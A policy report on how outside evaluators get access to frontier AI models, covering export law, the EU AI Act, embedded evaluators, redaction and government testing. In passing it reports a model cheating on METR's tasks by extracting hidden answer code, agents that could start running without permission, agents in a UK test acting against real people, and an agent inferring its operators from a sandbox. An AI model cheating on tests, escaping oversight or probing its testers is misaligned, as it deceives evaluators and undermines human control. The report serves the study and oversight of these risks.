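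Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, but the British institute still needs to check secrecy and export law. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for officials and government contractors to disclose certain protected information without authority. British export rules also cover electronic transfers, so sending the questions to Iowa could require a licence if they contain controlled technical detail. The institute could avoid both problems by writing unclassified stand-in questions, although they would measure a slightly different ability.

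### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government business. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

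For testing, the most important distinction is between deploying a model abroad and letting people use it from abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs. A foreign evaluator could therefore send questions to a closed Chinese model on servers in China, but putting a copy in a Singaporean enclave would probably count as an export. Technology already public through open-source releases is exempt, and since many leading Chinese models have open weights, evaluators can often test them without facing these restrictions.

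The API exemption probably covers AL1 access. It is less clear whether it still applies if the interface also returns activations or lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, because those could reveal the technology the draft is meant to keep in the country. It is also unclear how the rules treat a foreign evaluator who visits a Chinese company. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers controlled items that Chinese companies provide to foreigners, even inside China, but the catalogue belongs to a separate set of rules, which define an export as a transfer out of the country. An evaluator who studies a model in Beijing and then flies home with notes could plausibly be judged either to have exported technology or not.

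EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers in advance since the draft was published, even though the final catalogue is still pending. Anyone planning to move a Chinese model to a test site abroad should assume that registration is necessary now and that a licence requirement or a ban may follow.

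### What the European Union can demand

European law can force a company to allow a test. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through APIs or other suitable technical means.

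Developers' duties under this part of the Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Commission can demand access under Article 92, so the article helps an outside evaluator only if the Commission appoints it. The British institute has no equivalent right to demand access.

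The European Commission can pressure a company to give access to model weights stored in Iowa, because the EU AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It can't send officials to seize the machines, but it can fine the company, restrict the model or order it off the European market. A company that sells nothing in Europe can ignore these penalties, and the Commission also has less leverage over a model that a company has not yet released there.

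The Commission's power to demand a copy of the weights is more doubtful than its power to demand access, because Article 92 mentions APIs and source code but not weights. A company could offer to let evaluators run whatever analyses they like on the model without copying its weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access. The Commission might object that the company could still watch the test. Both sides could cite the Act's reference to "appropriate" means, and the power is too new for the courts to have settled the point. If Washington issued another letter like the one in June, the company could face a fine in Brussels for refusing access and a penalty at home for granting it.

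The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers outside evaluators more than the Act does. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They also commit to giving some evaluators free access to these models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

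The code lets companies provide that later access through an API, on their premises or on hardware they supply. They promise not to train on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who follow rules on responsible disclosure. They can still store and analyse evaluation results to assess and reduce risk, so the code does not provide mutual privacy.

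### Who can demand what is on the machines

Even if a test is lawful when it is run, both parties can face a legal order later. The country that hosts the machines has the most direct power, since its police can enter the building with a warrant and seize the machines. Some countries can also order people to decrypt data or hand over the keys, as Britain can under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. A treaty can shield a site from local courts, as it does for embassies, but ordinary data centres don't have this protection.

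The cloud company's home country can also demand data stored on the company's machines abroad. In 2013, American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused and won on appeal, but in 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce customer data in their possession, custody or control, even if they store it abroad. In 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, though he said it had not happened.

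In the Singapore pilot, for example, the confidential questions ran on Google's cloud. A Singaporean court could order a search of a data centre in Singapore, and an American court could order Google to produce data from any of its data centres. Both courts need grounds to do so, and an American warrant requires evidence of a crime. The risk is small for most test questions, but a government that has written questions about weapons may still not want any foreign court to be able to obtain them.

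Since August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let prosecutors and courts in one member state order service providers active in the Union to hand over data for criminal cases, wherever the data is stored. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work.

Some laws instead restrict disclosure to foreign authorities. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. The EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to prevent foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when this would conflict with European law. Such data could include model weights. An American provider with a server in Frankfurt could receive an order that it can't obey without breaking European law. A contract can require the provider to challenge the order in court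 and to give notice of it, unless the order forbids notice. If the provider can't read an enclave's memory, it may have nothing useful to hand over, but this depends on how secure the chip is against attacks by its owner.

The table sets out the position on 5 December 2026.

| Crossing | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights leave the country | No specific control since 19 November 2026; general export rules and letters to single companies remain. **Unsettled:** decryption in a foreign enclave | Draft of 16 October 2026 covers overseas deployment of restricted technology; advance registration already applies. **Unsettled:** the final catalogue | No specific control on weights; the general rules on dual-use technology apply |
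| Foreign evaluator queries the model from abroad | Usually not an export; Commerce required a licence for two models from 12 to 30 June 2026. **Unsettled:** whether it had the power | Draft exempts API access. **Unsettled:** activations and fine-tuning | No specific control |
| Foreign evaluator sees controlled technology inside the country | A deemed export, which may need a licence | The 2020 law covers controlled items provided to foreigners. **Unsettled:** technology in the draft catalogue | No general deemed-export rule; narrower limits on technical assistance |
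| Secret questions leave government hands | Barred for classified questions without clearances and an approved site. **Unsettled:** privately created nuclear information | State secrets law applies | Mostly national law, which differs by member state |
| An authority demands access or data | CLOUD Act (2018) reaches American providers' machines abroad | Intelligence law (2017) compels assistance; data law (2021) restricts disclosure to foreign authorities | Article 92, enforceable since 2 August 2026; e-Evidence orders since August 2026. **Unsettled:** a demand for the weights themselves |

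## Testing at the developer's premises

Testing on the developer's machines avoids most of the export problems, whether the evaluator connects remotely or sends staff to work on site.

Testing at the developer's premises adds the least risk to the security of the model's weights, because there is no second copy to guard. Evaluators are small organisations that attackers already target. METR believes that the attackers who targeted it in 2026 reached nothing sensitive, but a break-in at an evaluator that held a developer's weights could do lasting damage. Evaluators who work inside the company become insiders, though the company can vet them and supply their computers.

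Evaluators are least independent at the developer's premises because the developer, which has the most to lose from a bad result, also runs the machines, can read the traffic, and decides when access starts and ends.

### Testing over a remote connection

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In June 2026, it gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, including a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning. METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, but considered neither figure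 reliable.

METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. That month, METR (2026) also ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5. The tasks weren't hard enough to establish the model's upper limit, and METR then drew on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. A remote evaluator whose own tests are too easy to find a model's limit depends on what the developer chooses to share.

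Developers can give evaluators information about their operations as well as access to their models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI agents. METR investigated whether agents inside a company could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents could plausibly do this on a small scale, but could not make the operation very hard to stop. Testing the models alone could not have answered this question, because the answer also depends on each company's safeguards.

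Some risks also arise before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This is the best argument for sending evaluators into the company, which has the training runs, the monitoring records and the engineers who understand them. An enclave or a foreign test centre can't easily reproduce these.

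### Working inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies have also hosted shorter visits. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week exercise by one METR employee at Anthropic, and another at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Anthropic received a 26-page report after its visit, but only some METR staff saw it, in redacted form (METR, 2026). Embedded evaluators may therefore have no colleagues who can check their conclusions.

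An embedded engagement begins with vetting. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives unusually detailed terms for one such engagement. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A company could misuse vetting to exclude people who might ask difficult questions, so an evaluator should ask for written reasons whenever the company rejects someone.

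Under the contract, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended).

OpenAI made agreements with three other assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment and controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it.

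The fourth assessor, Goodfire, analyses models' internals and will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's task appears to involve white-box access. If so, OpenAI has given the deepest technical access to the assessor with the least independent role.

Accounts and equipment determine how much evaluators can find without asking. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Transluce has less access at OpenAI, and says it is not employee-like. It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read selected evaluations, safety documents and many transcripts. It can request more, but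 OpenAI decides.

Evaluators need to talk to employees, who can point them to records they didn't know existed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

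OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls well short of what Altman promised.

### Redaction and publication

Finally, the company checks the evaluator's draft for secrets and the evaluator publishes what remains. These are the terms of five recent arrangements:

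| Arrangement | The developer's control over the report | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI reviewed and approved it, and could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information | Anything that depends only on public information |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | No right of approval, but each company could redact or anonymise its own information | Any redactions METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
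| METR inside Anthropic | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what falls within them | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions and refused confirmations limit the conclusions |
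| Transluce inside OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models | What access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol gave METR the least protection. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material. METR changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

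Even without a veto, a company can remove most of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. This is plausible, because METR was studying how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and a competitor would want to know how. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It described Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which is broader than the agreed categories announced three weeks earlier. It is unclear whether the assessment came under the announced terms or separate ones.

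Readers got METR's conclusions but could not check much of the reasoning. Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, pointed out that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Outsiders who see only the conclusions can't tell whether an evaluator was rigorous or overly friendly.

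Although Anthropic could redact evidence, it did not control METR's conclusions, and METR disagreed with it publicly. In a review published the same day, METR accepted that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have reason to doubt a confident conclusion with little public evidence, especially if the evaluator doesn't mention redactions. The best remedy is to have someone outside the company read the full report and settle disputes over what to remove. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the wider organisation, so a government agency would be a better choice.

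The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to fix. Companies may use their strongest models internally long before releasing them, and Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise in that period.

### How a host could spoil a test

A developer could also interfere before there is anything to redact, most simply by giving the evaluator a different model from the one it releases. Meta did something similar in April 2025 on LMArena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes. It entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was tuned for conversation and labelled experimental, and that version reached second place. The downloadable version came 32nd when LMArena tested it later.

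After release, an evaluator can check whether the developer switched models by giving the public model the same prompts used in the test and comparing the two sets of answers statistically. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) used about ten answers per prompt to detect such differences. They found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models behaved differently from the weights Meta had published. A developer should have to explain any mismatch, but a mismatch does not prove cheating, because the developer may have kept training the model after the test.

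A published fingerprint of the weights makes it harder for the developer to submit one model for testing and release another. Before the test, the developer runs the weights file through a hash function and publishes the result, a short string that changes if even one weight changes. The string reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an auditor can later check whether the released model's weights produce the same string.

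The fingerprint doesn't prove that the server answering the evaluator has loaded that file. An embedded evaluator can watch staff compute the fingerprint on the server, but must still trust the company's software. Attestation by the chip is meant to remove the need for that trust. The same weights can also behave differently with another system prompt, an added filter or lower numerical precision, so the developer should record those settings too.

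A fingerprint doesn't help if the developer has a stronger model that it doesn't mention. According to METR, all four companies confirmed that the models they shared for the Frontier Risk Report were their best at the time. A remote evaluator can do little to check such a statement. Embedded staff are more likely to notice another model in use if they can talk freely to employees.

Because the developer can read the evaluator's questions, it could train on them. The British institute could check for this by using only a random half of its biology questions at this developer. If the developer's next model does much better on that half than on the other, the questions have probably leaked into its training. The institute can also retire each question after use, but that doesn't stop an employee from reading it.

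Embedding evaluators with the developer doesn't keep their test questions secret from it, because they would type the questions into the developer's computers. This matters less for Transluce, which will mostly study tests and transcripts that OpenAI already has. The developer's premises therefore suit an investigation of the developer's own records much better than a test with secret questions.

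A developer hosting a test can weaken it by allowing too little time. METR complained in 2025 that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 than earlier models such as o1 (TechCrunch, *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*). Evaluators can expose the problem by publishing when they had access and which tests they had to drop. A contract can prevent it by setting a minimum testing period that starts only once the evaluator's access works, and by barring the developer from releasing the model before the period ends.

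The developer can also end access altogether. In the Frontier Risk Report pilot, any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. The four named companies stayed, but under these terms a fifth could have left without the public knowing. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, so a missing name in the next edition would be a warning sign. Announcing the participants before work begins and giving the evaluator a right to publish any refusal or withdrawal would be safer. Transluce has part of this protection, because it will report every request for access and OpenAI's answer.

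### Money and relationships

Evaluators may also go easier on a company because they want it to invite them back. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that this made it slower to contest redactions in the Frontier Risk Report. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

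METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, which would otherwise cost a lot. It uses this access for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND programme, to a foundation whose main donors invested in Anthropic, but concedes there is no proof anyone intended the money for METR. METR has other resources, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

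Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that when Anthropic announced this, it said pooled or government funding would be better. If developers paid into a common fund and a separate body chose the evaluators, an evaluator would be less likely to lose its next job over a harsh report. The fund would also have to buy access to models, or evaluators would still depend on free access from the companies they test.

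Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for starting before such a fund exists. The company wants to be accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators with deep access can at least examine that material and publish their conclusions. By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, covering funding, access and independence.

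### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The daily work may be similar, but examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. In the United States, federal law lets national bank examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. Obstructing them can be a crime. Their agencies can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove its managers, and the bank can't make the examiners leave. If Anthropic refuses a request from METR, METR can do little except tell the public, as far as its contract allows. Gyges thinks the comparison is so misleading that it could undermine real regulation.

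Payment by the company is not the decisive difference between embedded AI evaluators and bank examiners. Banks' fees fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, but a bank can't withhold its fee because it dislikes a finding. The evaluators have more freedom in one respect, because they can publish some of what they find, while examiners' reports are normally confidential.

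Legal powers also achieve little if nobody uses them firmly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would move AI closer to the banking model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the leading laboratories, and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

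Evaluators under such a law would resemble bank examiners only if the company could not choose or remove them and faced a penalty for misleading them. The closest existing power is the one that Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission.

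## Testing in a government facility

A developer that hosts its evaluators controls what they see. In a government facility the evaluator is the host, so the developer can no longer watch the test as it happens. The developer also loses some control over its model, and how much depends on whether the government only sends queries to the model or holds a copy of the weights.

### What a government site adds

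Staff with security clearances can base test questions on secret information. Suppose intelligence files show that a group trying to make a biological weapon failed at one particular step. UK AISI could ask the model to solve that step, which a nonprofit wouldn't know to ask about. Marking the answer may also require secret information. UK AISI gave the ability to use national security information as one reason for states to run evaluations. If the questions are classified, the law may require the test to be run in a government facility.

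Classified facilities also have guarded buildings and networks with no internet connection. These help protect weights and contain a model under test.

Qualified staff may be harder to find than suitable buildings. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking and electronic spying agency, as the only federal body with the skills and staff to probe the leading models for weaknesses. That claim is probably too strong, given how many evaluations CAISI has completed, but few other agencies could run a demanding cyber test on classified premises.

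### Sending queries or holding the weights

Officials use the word "access" for several arrangements. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* lists three that the NSA could use: using a model through a service the company controls, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. With a company service, the developer keeps the weights and can cut the government off, which it can't easily do once a copy runs on government machines.

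Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 during the export control dispute of June 2026, when Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. This suggests that the agency relied at least partly on a company service, since it would have been less likely to lose the model if it had been running its own copy.

A "government environment" may also belong to a contractor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in May that US intelligence agencies run their classified AI models mainly on Amazon's cloud networks, because they had not budgeted enough for facilities that can house the newest chips. A developer sending weights to such a site should ask which Amazon staff could access the machines, especially since Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

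The chip shortage matters less for a test than for everyday use. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes up 1 TB, and one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips has about 1.4 TB of memory. A few such servers could run a question set, though running long agent tasks in parallel would take more. Moving the inference code could be harder. Google runs its Gemini models largely on chips of its own design, so running them on a government cluster of Nvidia chips might require new software and a check that the model still behaves the same way.

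The best-known precedent for a government facility holding a model's weights is at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, for scientists at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories. Running the model on Venado requires a copy of its weights there, so OpenAI was willing to let the weights of a closed model leave its own servers.

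But OpenAI agreed to this for scientific research. A company might not accept the same terms for a test designed to find fault with its model, or be willing to send a model it had not yet released. The announcement also didn't specify who could copy the file or how OpenAI would get it back.

In 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal information about nuclear weapons. This is a closer precedent for the testing itself, but Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale, so Anthropic had less to lose from a leak than it would with an unreleased model.

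| Case | What is publicly known | Who held the weights |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute's cyber tests, 2026 | The institute ran the test networks and could have the developers' filters switched off | Probably the developers |
| CAISI's evaluations | More than 40 by May 2026, with agreements that allow classified testing | Unclear |
| NSA's use of Mythos, 2026 | Experimental use, which the June dispute interrupted | Probably Anthropic, at least in part |
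| Nuclear test of Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | The test took place in a top-secret environment | Unclear |
| OpenAI at Los Alamos, 2025 | OpenAI agreed to install a model for research | The laboratory, under the announced plan |

None of these cases clearly combines an unreleased model, government-held weights and a secret test. A developer that agrees to all three should therefore expect to negotiate the terms from scratch.

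### CAISI and its taskforce

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department. It is the US government's main contact for companies that want their models tested. Its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. The agreements are voluntary and build on earlier partnerships that CAISI renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's AI policy.

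CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow, but don't require, testing in classified environments, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reported that the tests will take place there. NIST doesn't say how many of CAISI's evaluations so far were classified.

Evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests, and CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government who give feedback on its work. This brings in knowledge that a standards agency lacks, but it also increases the number of people who might handle a model that the developer has supplied without its usual safeguards. The developer should ask for a list of the agencies involved in each test and what each may do with the model.

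### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump gave the national security agencies a larger role through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models exceed that threshold, after consulting other officials.

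The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers, which works in three steps:

1. While a model is still in development, its developer can ask the government whether it meets the threshold.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

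The process allows at most 30 days, which leaves little time to spare. Charnock and colleagues put even black-box testing at 20 business days or more, or at least 28 calendar days. The process also measures only cyber abilities, so the biology test would have to take place under another arrangement, such as one of CAISI's agreements.

To protect the developer, the order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirement on use matters most to a company that fears the government will keep its model and use it. However, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company that wants a binding promise to delete the weights needs a separate contract.

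Under the order, the testing section also can't be read as allowing the government to require licences or approval for new models. This doesn't limit what the government can do under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce used export law to impose the licence requirement on Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

### The unpublished framework

The White House presented the framework for evaluating AI models to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on 4 August 2026. It has no plans to publish the framework, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

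Nolan (2026) reported some of the framework's terms in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, drawing on other press reports and a person familiar with the briefing. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though officials have not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would run the review. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it.

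Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a company could make only limited use of its new model while the government tested it.

Developers are also supposed to submit models as close to launch as possible. This addresses a problem the UK institute had with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works for many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before release. A late test examines something closer to what the public will get, but it leaves less time to fix what the testers find and misses dangers that arise during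 training.

The review may be less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but doesn't identify the models or the legal basis. If the report is right, a developer that submits a model for testing risks having to delay its release.

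### The UK institute's cyber range

The UK institute has published much more about how it tests. Its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a government-run test site that simulates a company network. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak route for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has none, so a model has to discover its own way in.

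The institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, with its cyber safeguards off. The model broke into the network in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, taking a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, though no login details. They started like an attacker who already had a foothold, so the test doesn't show that they could have broken in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

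The range also had automated defences but no security team responding to attacks, and it was smaller than most company networks. The institute still considers the result a minimum for what the models can do.

Internet access was off throughout, so the setup error had no consequences outside the range. In July, by contrast, agents in another UK AISI test took action against real people. After that incident, the institute decided that staff must justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It also began adding live monitoring and tighter network controls. In October, it published an update on these changes and the work still to do.

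Mistakes can also happen at a classified site, where they could be worse. A model that can break into a hardened network shouldn't run on one that holds real secrets. The safest arrangement is a separate set of machines with no route to the agency's working systems, even if those systems are cut off from the internet.

The developer may still be able to observe a test run on government machines. If OpenAI ran the model on its own servers, as seems likely, everything the model found in the range passed through those servers as text. OpenAI could have learned much of the layout of a network that took five months to build. An agent may also discover information its task doesn't require. In April 2026, the institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had named the organisation, inferred who was operating it and pieced together a timeline of some of its research. A classified test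 of this kind therefore needs the model to run inside the facility as well.

The developer and the public also learned the results at different times. OpenAI published its own safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, four days after the test ended, and said it had launched the model with tighter cyber safeguards than those on the version the institute tested. The institute published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch.

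### When the tester wants the model

A spy agency may want to use the abilities it is testing for. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an industry event in the summer of 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and would use it, according to Defense One. A government directive from June required intelligence and defence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. *The New York Times* has reported, according to Defense One, that the NSA already uses Mythos experimentally to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

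Anthropic has helped with this work, despite its legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a *Financial Times* report, describes about six Anthropic engineers working at the NSA to adapt Mythos for intelligence use. Whether the agency uses it in offensive operations is unconfirmed.

Refusing a test wouldn't keep advanced models away from the NSA, which can get them by agreement with their developers. The danger for a developer is that a copy supplied for testing, with its safeguards removed, ends up in operational use on terms it never accepted. The order's requirement on use is meant to address that. A contract could also require a separate testing team and a date for deleting the weights. The developer would have difficulty checking that the agency had kept its promises, because it would need staff with the clearances to inspect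 a classified system.

The NSA's interest also has an advantage. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and the NSA brought forward its public warning to move to newer encryption. An ordinary evaluator could have measured the progress, but the NSA was better placed to judge which government systems it threatened.

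### Secret results

A test can't reassure people outside government if they never learn the result or the standard. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Rep. Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian-led body in charge of frontier AI, argued that this work doesn't belong inside the national security apparatus.

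By early September, the dispute had led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, amid allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The advocacy group Protect Democracy criticised how little the agencies had revealed. The allegations are unproven, but secrecy makes them hard to disprove.

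CAISI may also have become more secretive. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) refers to reports in June that officials had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd supported the NSA's involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, pointing out that its public work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid them. CAISI and the UK institute still published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July.

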